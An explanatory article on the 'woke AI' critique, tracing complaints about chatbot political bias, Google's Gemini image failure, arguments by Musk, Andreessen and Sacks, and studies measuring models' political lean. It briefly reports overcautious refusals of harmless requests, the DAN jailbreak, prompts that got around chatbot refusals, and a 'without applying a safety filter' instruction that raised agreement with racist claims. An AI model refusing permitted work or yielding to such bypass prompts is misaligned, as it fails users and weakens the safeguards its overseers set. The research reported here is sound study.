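# The "woke AI" critique: whether safety training makes chatbots politically biased, and the 2025 executive order

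## What critics of "woke AI" argue, and how the argument arose

Critics of "woke AI" argue that the work AI companies do under the names of ethics, safety and alignment (making a system behave as people intend) builds progressive politics into their products. American conservatives have made this argument since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in July 2025 President Donald Trump turned it into federal purchasing policy by executive order. The argument's best-known proponents come from the technology industry: Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI; Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z); and David Sacks, an investor and podcast host who was the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026.

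Critics of "woke AI" use "woke" as a term of disapproval. Snopes quotes a dictionary that defines this sense as liberal, especially on racial and social justice, in a way that seems unreasonable or extreme. Musk was writing about a "woke mind virus" by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released.

### How developers make a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text to produce language. Developers build the model in stages, and much of the dispute is about which stage its political leanings come from.

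Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next word in text that comes largely from the internet. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example of completing "instead of turning left, she turned ___". From billions of such sentences, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason. OpenAI acknowledged that it also learns some of the biases in those sentences. The result is a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant.

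Post-training is all the training that then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example dialogues. In preference tuning, human or AI raters judge its answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful answers. Other parts teach tone, format and how to follow instructions. In 2023, OpenAI's human reviewers worked from written guidelines, some narrow ("do not complete requests for illegal content") and some broad ("avoid taking a position on controversial topics"). The model generalised from their ratings to requests no reviewer had seen.

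The system prompt comes last. It contains the standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives the model before the user's message, and changing it requires no training.

Political content can enter through the choice of text, through the guidelines and the raters' own opinions, or through the system prompt. *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means* (Oremus, 2025) interviews Fabio Motoki, a researcher at the University of East Anglia, who named roughly the same three places where a developer might try to remove bias and warned that each attempt can make answers less useful or accurate. Adding bias is easier. *How Chatbots became Political* describes how the researcher David Rozado further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on partisan sources, using *The New Yorker* to make LeftWingGPT and *National Review* to make RightWingGPT. The training cost about $2,000 in total. His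 experiment shows that later training can cheaply tilt a model in either direction, but not whether any company's safety training did so.

### The first complaints

The early evidence consisted mostly of paired requests. For *ChatGPT Goes Woke*, an early 2023 article in the conservative magazine National Review, the writer asked ChatGPT for a story in which Trump beats Joe Biden in the 2020 election. The chatbot declined, under the banner "False Election Narrative Prohibited", but readily wrote a story in which Hillary Clinton beats Trump. It would not write that Trump lost through voter fraud, but it wrote that Stacey Abrams lost the 2018 race for governor of Georgia through voter suppression. It also refused to write a story about Biden being corrupt but wrote one about Trump being corrupt. The writer conceded that several of the right-wing ideas in the test were false, but complained that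 ChatGPT applied a double standard.

The corruption pair is stronger evidence of bias than the election pair. Both election stories are fiction about a candidate who lost, but in early 2023 only the Trump story matched a false claim that was still circulating widely. A rule against current misinformation could therefore explain the different treatment without any preference between parties. No such rule explains the corruption pair. ChatGPT's stated reason for protecting Biden was that he is a public figure, which is also true of Trump.

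The most widely shared example was ChatGPT's refusal to write a poem admiring Trump, though it would write one for Biden. *Biased AI?*, from the media-ratings site AllSides, reported that one of the site's editors got this result on 31 January 2023. *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (Guynn, 2023) described another user's attempt, in which ChatGPT said it could not produce "partisan" content and then praised Biden as "a leader with a heart so true". Researchers at Brookings reproduced the refusal in mid-April and found it gone by early May. National Review later accepted that ChatGPT would now write the Trump poem, but still thought it described Biden's record more favourably.

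Other users looked for absurd answers. The Daily Beast's *Why 'Woke' Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields* recounts how a *Washington Free Beacon* journalist got ChatGPT to say that uttering a racial slur is never morally permissible. In the scenario that spread online, the slur would have averted a nuclear apocalypse.

All this was good evidence that ChatGPT treated some requests unequally in the spring of 2023, but it wasn't evidence of motive. It was also poor evidence of how often the unequal treatment happened, because people post the screenshots that outrage them and a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

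OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted "shortcomings around bias" and said that more neutral defaults would take time. In a post of 16 February 2023, OpenAI called many of the complaints valid and published part of its reviewer guidelines, which told reviewers not to favour any political group. It described any bias that still emerged as "bugs, not features". The company promised reviewers clearer instructions on controversial figures and planned to publish their aggregate demographics, because their backgrounds might be a source of bias. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, conceded to Guynn that no AI system can be politically neutral, but said OpenAI had "overcorrected" to avoid repeating the failure of Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that began posting racial slurs.

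### The Gemini images

A year later Google gave the critics a much stronger case. In early February 2024 it added a feature to its Gemini app that could generate images of people. When users asked for Vikings, Nazis and America's Founding Fathers, it returned Black, Asian and Native American people in those roles. Gizmodo (2024) also noted that it apparently refused to generate images of white people. The pictures went viral in the third week of the month, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Google switched the feature off on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

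The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, Google's senior vice president responsible for search, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature, which ran on the image model Imagen 2, to avoid known failures of such tools, including violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted users anywhere in the world who asked for football players to see more than one type of person. According to Raghavan, the tuning for variety made no allowance for requests where variety is plainly false, such as those for a particular historical setting. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Raghavan apologised and wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should have worked.

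Critics took this as proof, because the company itself had traced false pictures of history to its own effort at diversity. Andreessen said of the AI industry's "censorship machine" that "it's 100 percent intentional", and MRC Free Speech America (2024), a project of the conservative Media Research Center, applied the remark to Gemini. Raghavan insisted that the result "wasn't what we intended". These statements conflict less than they appear to. Google meant to diversify its pictures of people, but nothing in Raghavan's account suggests that it meant to do so for pictures of German soldiers in 1943.

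The episode shows that a developer's well-meant adjustment can make output false. It is weaker evidence about chatbots' opinions, because it concerned who appears in a picture, not what a model writes about taxes or abortion. Raghavan also did not specify whether "tuning" meant further training or instructions added to the user's request, so the case cannot be attributed specifically to safety training. The adjustment addressed a real problem, since Oremus cites research, including an analysis by *The Washington Post*, in which image generators often reinforced ethnic, religious and gender stereotypes.

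### Musk, Andreessen and Sacks

Musk's version is the oldest of the three and the most alarming. In December 2022 he tweeted that training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", is deadly. His reasoning is that a company that rewards a model for the approved answer over the true one teaches it to deceive, and that a powerful system with that habit, or with warped priorities, is dangerous to everyone. His favourite example, reported in AM 920 The Answer's *Musk issues woke AI warning*, is that some chatbots rated misgendering someone as worse than global thermonuclear war. A superhuman AI with that ranking might conclude that the only certain way to prevent misgendering is to kill all humans. Musk's remedy was to build a competitor, which he first called "TruthGPT" and described in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023) as a "maximum truth-seeking A.I."; it became Grok.

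TIME's *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI* objected that Musk was conflating LLMs' tendency to assert falsehoods confidently with the largely separate matter of companies' efforts to make them less racist and sexist. The objection is right about ordinary errors, such as invented court cases, which don't result from trying to avoid offense. It looks weaker after Gemini, where an effort at inclusiveness did produce falsehoods. Musk's second step is still conjecture, because a strange answer to a forced comparison is weak evidence of what a system would do with power.

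Andreessen argues from the history of social media, which he saw up close as a member of Facebook's board. In "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay his firm a16z published in June 2023, he objects to AI alignment where, by his account, it means preventing harm to society through hate speech and misinformation. He dismisses the other fear, that AI will decide to kill humanity, as a "category error", because software is not alive and wants nothing. He asks whose values AI should be aligned with. He accepts that no platform can permit everything, and that almost every society agrees on banning child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argues that once a company can restrict the worst material, governments and activists press it to restrict more, a slippery slope he calls "an inevitability". He says the people behind social media moderation and those behind AI alignment belong to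 the same narrow group, America's "coastal elites". He thinks the stakes are higher with AI because he expects it to become the "control layer" through which people deal with everything else.

By December 2024 his tone had hardened. He told Bari Weiss of *The Free Press* that AI companies "were born woke" and that political control of AI would be a thousand times more dangerous than control of social media, "maybe a million times" (UnHerd, 2024). He also explicitly tied his argument to Musk's (Hot Air, 2024).

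Andreessen is wrong to speak of "inevitability", because restrictions have loosened as well as tightened. ChatGPT stopped refusing to praise Trump in verse within months. YouTube relaxed its rules on election denial in 2023, and Meta ended its fact-checking programme in 2025. Roose's *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* lists both reversals as successes for conservative pressure. Andreessen's argument still supports a more modest claim, that whoever controls the tools for restricting answers will face pressure from both parties over how to use them.

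Sacks came to the subject as a commentator. In February 2023 his podcast *All-In* discussed ChatGPT's "trust and safety layer" and a trick users had found to get past it, called DAN ("Do Anything Now"), according to the All-In Podcast Summary's *Toxic out-of-control trains, regulators, and AI*. Preference tuning alters the model itself, and the base model has already absorbed whatever leanings its training text contained, so the word "layer" misleadingly suggests a political filter over a neutral machine.

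Sacks broadened the charge once he was in office. The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* reported that he found the term "woke AI" too weak, citing a16z's *David Sacks*, a November 2025 podcast episode. He preferred "Orwellian AI", meaning AI that lies and "rewrites history in real time" for a political agenda. He objected in part to state laws against "algorithmic discrimination", which he says force developers to build diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) into their models. Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* summarizes his opponents' answer, which is that the real risk is powerful systems without oversight. By May 2026, after leaving the post, he was endorsing Musk's argument about lying almost word for word. Benzinga's *David Sacks Backs Elon Musk On AI Bias, Warns Systems Could 'Lie'*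 quotes his reason: "then the AI can lie to us about what it's doing."

Musk, Andreessen and Sacks disagree about AI risk. Musk fears that AI could kill people, Andreessen considers that fear superstitious, and Sacks is less pessimistic than Musk and worries most about a government that uses AI to "surveil us, control us, censor us". They also differ, though less sharply, on where the bias comes from. Andreessen blames the staff of AI companies and the governments and activists that pressure them. Sacks also blames government, particularly state laws on algorithmic discrimination and President Biden's executive order on AI, which he said promoted DEI values in models. Roose quotes Musk lamenting that the bias is "tough to remove, because there is so much woke content on the internet". That would place at least part of the cause in pretraining, before any safety team works on the model.

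People also disagree about what an unbiased model would look like. Sacks has written that AI should be "politically unbiased and strive for the truth". Nonzero's *The David Sacks Problem(s)* asked in reply whether truth is then whatever the average voter believes, and offered American support for invading Iraq in 2003 as a test. The two goals can conflict, since on some questions the accurate answer will please one party more than the other.

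Officials took up the complaint in 2025. House Republicans subpoenaed AI developers in March over possible collusion with the Biden administration, and in July Missouri's attorney general opened an investigation into chatbots' answers about Trump. By 2026 the complaint had shifted from refusals to news sources. Fox News reported on crude posts from the deleted Reddit account of Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, and days later asked three chatbots for the latest developments about him. Gemini listed four favourable items before vaguely mentioning his "past online footprint". ChatGPT mentioned the Reddit posts, but as something Republicans were using against him, and Anthropic's Claude cited only an older controversy. The Media Research Center's president told Fox News that such tools "can no longer be considered neutral". Google responded that it designs Gemini not to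 favour any ideology or candidate.

One question about one candidate in one week is too little evidence for that conclusion, and a search tool may miss a report a few days old for mundane reasons. The complaint is also about which news sites a chatbot retrieves and relies on, which may not involve safety training.

### The four claims

Put together, the critique consists of four claims:

1. Chatbots lean left.
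2. Safety training put the lean there.
3. The lean makes answers less true or less fair.
4. The government should use its purchasing to correct it.

Proponents usually make these four claims together, but each needs its own evidence. If chatbots lean left because of the text they learned from, as Musk's remark about the internet implies, the first claim would be true and the second at least partly wrong. The third does not follow from the first, because a measurable lean is not necessarily a fault. A person could also accept the first three and reject the fourth because they share the fear Sacks describes, of "government and corporate power" joining together.

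### What "safety" covers

The second claim depends on a word that AI companies use for several different activities.

Fairness and ethics work aims to stop a system from demeaning groups of people or leaving them out, for instance by repeating the racism in its training text. Google's attempt to have Gemini show a range of people was an example. Trust and safety moderation, a term from social media, means deciding which content a product will not provide. *Fortune* gives the example of OpenAI preventing ChatGPT from answering prompts about hateful, violent or adult content, and the refusals that *National Review* collected on vaccines and election fraud seem to be moderation of the same kind. Work on loss of control and catastrophic misuse deals with systems that people might be unable to correct or stop, or that could help someone cause mass death. In a post on its plans for highly capable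 AI, OpenAI proposed independent audits before release, agreed limits on the growth of computing power for new models, and public standards for when to halt a training run. None of these proposals concerns what a chatbot writes about politicians such as Stacey Abrams.

The Gemini affair was mainly a failure of fairness work and partly one of moderation, and it did not involve loss of control. The historical pictures came from tuning the model to show a variety of people, and the refusals came from excess caution. Raghavan describes a single tuning effort that covered both the range of people shown and violent or sexual images.

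In an interview on The Jordan Harbinger Show, Andreessen distinguished between people worried that AI would kill everybody and others who had "hijacked" their movement to impose speech controls, to the annoyance of the original members. His history of the vocabulary is doubtful, because researchers who fear extinction use "alignment" as their own term. The show's list of resources for the episode includes "Aligning Advanced AI with Human Interests", from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups with that fear. Andreessen dropped the distinction a few months after his June essay. His October 2023 manifesto, quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), puts "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" on one list of enemy ideas.

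Critics can fairly reply that the companies erased the distinction between content moderation and AI safety first. People move between the two fields. Dave Willner helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and later became head of trust and safety at OpenAI, according to the introduction to his talk in the RSM speaker series, *moderating AI and moderating with AI*. A Lawfare podcast introduced another OpenAI employee, Brian Fuller, as working on policies to keep AI "safe, aligned, and socially beneficial." The methods overlap too. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it presented moderation and accuracy as one achievement. In a passage that *Democratic Simulacra* quotes, the company reported that it had spent six months making the model "safer and more aligned," and that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely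 to give factual answers.

This reply is largely correct about post-training. If the same raters use the same guidelines to teach a model to withhold bomb recipes and to avoid offence, any slant in the raters or the guidelines can affect both lessons. A company therefore cannot dismiss the worry by pointing out that bombs are not a partisan issue. But a shared method does not determine which way a model leans, since Rozado used one procedure to make both a left-wing model and a right-wing one. The reply also does not apply to audits, computing limits or rules for stopping a training run, because these do not shape a model's answers.

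Sacks has attacked catastrophic-risk groups on other grounds. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it of turning the public against AI. Yet some of his evidence of woke AI came from one of these groups. According to Rude Vulture's *David Sacks Discusses 'Woke AI' That Devalues White Men by Default*, he cited a study by the Center for AI Safety, which is best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. In the study, an OpenAI model appeared to value people from Nigeria and Pakistan above people from Germany and the United States.

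## Whether chatbots lean left, and how that is measured

Calling an answer biased implies a standard for an unbiased one, and studies of chatbots use several. Some studies use questionnaires to place a model on a left-right scale and treat the midpoint as neutral. Other studies compare a model's positions with public opinion, or ask readers whether its answers seem slanted. Some developers test for even-handedness, which means treating requests from opposing political sides with equal care, depth and willingness. They send paired requests and compare the results, as ChatGPT's early critics did.

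The same answer can meet one baseline for neutrality and fail another. Suppose a chatbot is asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, and it sets out the arguments on each side without choosing. That answer is at the midpoint, and most readers would probably call it fair. But it is to the left of the American public, since Gallup has found majority support for the death penalty for decades. An answer endorsing the death penalty would match majority opinion but depart from the midpoint. Neither answer is enough to tell whether the chatbot is even-handed, because if asked for essays, it might still write a passionate one for abolition and a grudging one for retention.

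### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 *The Washington Post* tested six models on 30 political questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written to resemble what people might ask a chatbot (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The *Post* queried the models through their APIs, the interfaces developers use to build on a model, with a system prompt that limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The *Post* then asked every model each question five times and had a small OpenAI model classify the repeated answers. That model agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases, and the share of answers in each category stayed fairly stable.

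OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to 30 political questions, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (which the right-wing social network Gab markets as conservative), 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. It was only 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides in the other 93%. GPT-5.5 favoured abolishing the electoral college, higher taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care, and gave one exclusively right-leaning answer. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including one on trans rights that matched Elon Musk's public stance. The gap between Claude and Grok is a single answer, so only the large differences between models mean much.

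OpenAI told the *Post* that it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. Anthropic argued that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, because Claude normally has more room for context.

Anthropic's objection can be tested. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, used the *Post*'s instructions and got similar results, then relaxed the conditions step by step. The last step dropped "fringe" questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. It kept only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

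| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43% |
| No 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt, no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

Dropping the fringe questions is debatable because it changes what the test covers as well as its conditions. But most of the fall came earlier, with all 30 questions included. The *Post*'s 80% therefore greatly overstates how often GPT-5.5 gives a one-sided answer when it can write at length.

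The *Post*'s scoring would also miss answers that mention both sides but still favour one. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescored the replication's answers for overall leaning. Their ratings still show a left lean, but a much milder one than the headline figure suggests. They rated 67% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly left. They rated 81% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers even-handed and 16% centre-left.

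The ranking of the models is even less certain. The company Vetto had a simulated user hold political conversations of 26 to 30 messages with five models, and a panel of four AI judges scored the models' neutrality. Grok 4.3 came first, passing 72% of the time on a single attempt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 30%. Gemini evidently gives balanced short answers but does worse when a user keeps pressing it, at least by those judges' standards.

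### Newer models and the midterm elections

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now offers Grok, have released newer models since the *Post*'s test. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 on the coming midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) quotes the prompt, which asked whom to vote for in a given race and added, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." GPT picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok picked the Republican in 92%. The district's own politics had a limited effect on the answers. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

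Those percentages leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says each model gave 1,437 responses across 479 races, including 313 refusals from GPT and 375 from Grok. Both could search the web. In a follow-up without search, where the researchers also listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Its Republican picks may therefore depend heavily on what it finds online. In the main test, Grok's search results included posts on X in 41% of answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%.

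OpenAI replied that the API does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. ChatGPT and the Grok app both refuse the same request, but Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, reports that Parikh later got around both refusals with simple prompts and received largely the same recommendations. The test shows which side each model recommends when a user rules out a balanced answer. It is poor evidence of what voters normally read, and the article cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of Americans said they used chatbots for election information.

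### What readers perceive

The *Post* took its questions from a 2025 study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford. They collected answers from 24 models on 30 topics, removed the models' names and had Americans compare the answers in pairs for political slant. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

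*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, respondents from both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans rated the slant as stronger. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's, and those of Musk's xAI second. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. In one answer that respondents placed on the left, an Alibaba model said that ending the death penalty "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", but didn't mention victims' families or deterrence.

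Hall's essay *AI’s Political Architecture* reports a later run, on the major models available by late summer 2025. This time Grok scored as the most left-leaning. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models shown. (Hall discloses paid advisory work for Meta and for a16z's cryptocurrency arm, on unrelated matters.)

The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive part of this evidence. If only Republicans had seen a slant, their suspicion of technology companies might explain it. But perception is a limited measure, because a reader with a false belief may see an accurate answer as slanted, and Hall accepts that an answer can seem neutral and be wrong. The three researchers told Fox Business (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*) that they had measured how models look to users by default, not what the companies intended.

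### Role-play instead of questions

When asked for its opinion, a model often politely declines to give one. To get past this, *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) gave eight models 20 role-play scenarios, each with four stages of rising pressure. In one scenario, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings, a privacy group asks the model's character to sue, crime falls, and then the cameras flag the character by mistake.

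Three AI judges rated every response from 0 to 20 on ten traits. The benchmark treats five as conservative, among them tradition and individual responsibility, and five as liberal, among them egalitarianism and collective responsibility. The overall score is

score = Σ *wᵢ* (*sᵢ* − 10)

where *sᵢ* is the rating for a trait and *wᵢ* its weight, negative for conservative traits and positive for liberal ones. The weights add up to zero and their absolute values to ten, so the score runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

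Seven of the eight models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok 4.1 averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The models did not lean left on every issue. All eight would have let speakers with "extreme views" give a talk, and none supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools.

Zero is a doubtful midpoint here. When Khetan and Khetan had the judges score a deliberately balanced answer, it got +15.5. Part of the reason is probably that the benchmark counts "nuanced pragmatism" as liberal and "moral certainty" as conservative, so a careful two-sided answer scores as more liberal. Measured from +15.5, the seven models still lean left by roughly 9 to 23 points, and Grok leans right by about 23. Khetan and Khetan also acknowledge that, because the test uses role-play, the values may belong to the character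 the model is playing.

### The objection to compass tests

Much of the older evidence comes from forced-choice tests, which make the model pick from fixed answers. The best known, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and places the respondent on an economic and a social axis. In 2024 Rozado gave political tests to 24 models. AllSides' *A.I. IS left-wing and biased against conservatives, study confirms* (2024) summarised their answers as largely "Progressive", "Democratic" and "Green".

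Tests that force a model to pick an answer have no option for "there are good arguments on both sides". Tam (2026) argues in *The Neutral Mask* that they therefore cannot distinguish a model with left-wing positions from one whose forced answers happen to match those positions. Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, 84 unfinished sentences to complete in its own words, on topics ranging from abortion ("Abortion access in America should be...") to the best way to cook a steak. The assistant version of the model produced neutral text on all 84. On abortion, it called the issue complex and began listing arguments on each side.

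The tests' other weakness is their sensitivity to wording. Röttger and colleagues questioned the tests' reliability in "Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?" (2024). To measure the problem, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave the compass test to eight open models from Google and Alibaba in 14 languages for *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and other conditions. Changing only the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10. Some instructions had much larger effects. When the researchers told models in a chat format to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", agreement with a claim of racial superiority rose by 1.3 steps on a four-step scale.

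The larger models still leaned left and libertarian on average. About 70% of the largest Google model's answers pointed that way, where chance would give 50%. The smallest scored near the centre, but exactly half its answers pointed left, so its apparent centrism probably came from random answers. When Debevc and colleagues told the models to answer as centrists, the largest Google model chose the "strongly" options far less often, but nearly as many of its answers pointed left. A score near the middle can therefore come from random answers or from mild ones that mostly lean the same way.

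Antipov (2026), in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, reports steadier results from 16 leading models. Fifteen scored on the left in dozens of runs, and reordering or rewording the questions barely changed the results.

Chatbots also lean left when they write freely, so forced choices alone don't explain the general lean. The readers in the 2025 study saw it in ordinary prose, and the LessWrong replication found a mild version in GPT-5.5 without the *Post*'s constraints. Rozado compared chatbots' wording with speeches in Congress and found that every chatbot he tested wrote more like Democrats than Republicans. Tam's result is an exception, but it comes from one small, old model.

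A chatbot's exact position on a political compass is unreliable, and no simple label fits Grok. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that Grok had moved right on the Political Compass Test, while a Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Gab's Arya scored as the most conservative of seven chatbots on both quizzes, but half its answers in the *Post*'s test were purely left-leaning. A developer can apparently train a model to choose conservative quiz answers without changing how it explains an issue.

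### How developers test themselves

Anthropic trains Claude to pass what it calls an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing a political view accurately enough that the people who hold it would recognise it as their own. Harvey (2025), in *Anthropic*, reports that the company published a bias test of six models in November 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini, Grok and Llama, and released the data so that competitors could check it. The test measures even-handedness using paired prompts. The company's report on Claude Opus 4.5 also covered how readily the model offers opposing perspectives and how often it refuses. Anthropic told the *Post* that it tests for bias before every launch.

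OpenAI built its own evaluation, which uses about 500 prompts, divides bias into five kinds and has an AI model grade the answers. The company says ChatGPT should be "objective by default", and Google states a similar aim for Gemini. xAI has taken a different approach with Grok. Khetan and Khetan quote a system prompt that allows the model to ignore a user's restrictions when a subjective political question forces a partisan answer or a particular format.

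Anthropic's claims and the *Post*'s findings could both be true. A model that wrote equally good essays for and against a wealth tax would show no bias on paired prompts, but it would show bias under the *Post*'s method if it recommended the tax when asked for its view in 30 words.

The weakness of these evaluations is that the companies grade their own chatbots, often with their own models. Hall praises both companies' methods but argues that a model may not detect biases it absorbed in training, and that AI ratings of slant often differ from Americans' ratings. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) supports this concern. The models tested often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19% of "Far Left" content but only 2% of "Far Right" content. Brookings adds that outsiders cannot tell how the companies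 built their tests or whether a developer could game them.

Developers also choose which comparisons to publish. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), written by the model's developer, ranks Palmyra x6 as the most even-handed of the models the developer ran through the *Post*'s test, saying it presented both sides on 80% of questions. In the *Post*'s own run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had presented both sides on 93%.

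### Whether neutrality is itself a position

Many scholars think no developer could make a chatbot fully neutral, because a middle position is still a position. Giving both sides equal space tends to help whichever side is stronger, or to protect the status quo. It also requires someone to decide which views deserve a hearing. In the *Post*'s test, only Gemini offered an argument for conquering territory. A strict both-sides rule would require such an argument, but many people would find it repellent. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told the *Post* that neutrality is "only one of the values that we actually care about". She worries more about harm to vulnerable people.

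Hall's practical reply is that Democrats, Republicans and independents in the perception study all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted, ahead of answers that favoured their own party. Instructing models to be neutral made their answers seem less biased, and readers trusted them more. However, Brookings cites Stanford research in which users tended to prefer models that shared their beliefs. The popularity of unslanted answers does show that a balanced default would be acceptable across party lines, which is a good reason for a company with customers in both parties to adopt one. It can't show that balance is free of politics.

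Hall wants models to set out the competing views when a question depends on values and to state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. In February 2024, by contrast, a user asked Gemini whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it answered that this was for each person to decide. Hall concedes that deciding which questions are settled is "enormously difficult".

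## Whether safety training causes the lean, and whether the lean is a fault

Researchers look for the source of a political lean by comparing a base model with the tuned version made from it. If the base model is neutral and the tuned version leans left, the lean probably arose during post-training. This method requires a base model that anyone can download, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the ones behind their chatbots.

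### Base models and tuned models

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, put 89 political statements to 11 models, including base and tuned versions from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families. The statements came from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. The researchers prompted the models in 30 different ways, mostly let them answer in free text, and used a classifier to mark whether each answer agreed with the statement. They scored each model as

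bias = [(*A*ᵣ − *D*ᵣ) − (*A*ₗ − *D*ₗ)] / 2

where *A*ᵣ and *D*ᵣ are the shares of answers that agreed and disagreed with right-wing statements, and *A*ₗ and *D*ₗ are the same shares for left-wing statements. The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The base models scored around zero, and in all three families the tuned versions scored further left. Even the most left-leaning model was only about halfway to the end of the scale.

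As with the compass tests, a score near zero can come from random answers instead of centrist views. On this test, a model that agreed with every statement, left-wing or right-wing, would also score zero. The base models' scores also depended heavily on the prompt. One Llama base model scored moderately left when asked for its opinion and strongly right when asked to "please respond". Faulborn and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't train base models to answer questions.

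*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested base and tuned models on policy questions from a survey of 60,000 American voters. To check whether the order of the options affected the answers, it asked each question five times with "support" first and five times with "oppose" first. One base model, Mistral Nemo, chose whichever option came first, so the study excluded it. The other three gave the same answer in either order more than 85% of the time. On a scale from about −5 (strongly Democratic) to +5 (strongly Republican), these base models mostly scored near the centre, although Llama 3.1 70B already scored between weak and strong Democrats on the 2022 questions. After post-training, all three scored around −2.75 on those questions, close to the average strong Democrat's −3.06. The shift ranged from 1.0 points for Llama to 3.4 for Alibaba's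 Qwen.

These base models were fairly stable, but their answers mixed liberal and conservative positions almost evenly, so the two cancelled out in the average. The tuned versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. Tam gives examples of the same mixture in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose base version had learned in pretraining to imitate partisans of both kinds. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and a sentence about abortion access with "a right, not a privilege".

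Tam's tuned version wrote neutral text on every prompt, which seems to contradict the leftward shift. Much of the difference comes from the type of question. When Aldahoul and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B pick a side in Supreme Court cases, it came out to the left of Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. Tam also used tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. The pattern survived post-training but no longer determined what the model wrote. Tam warns that steering the model, for instance by amplifying a user's party identity, can bring the partisan text back.

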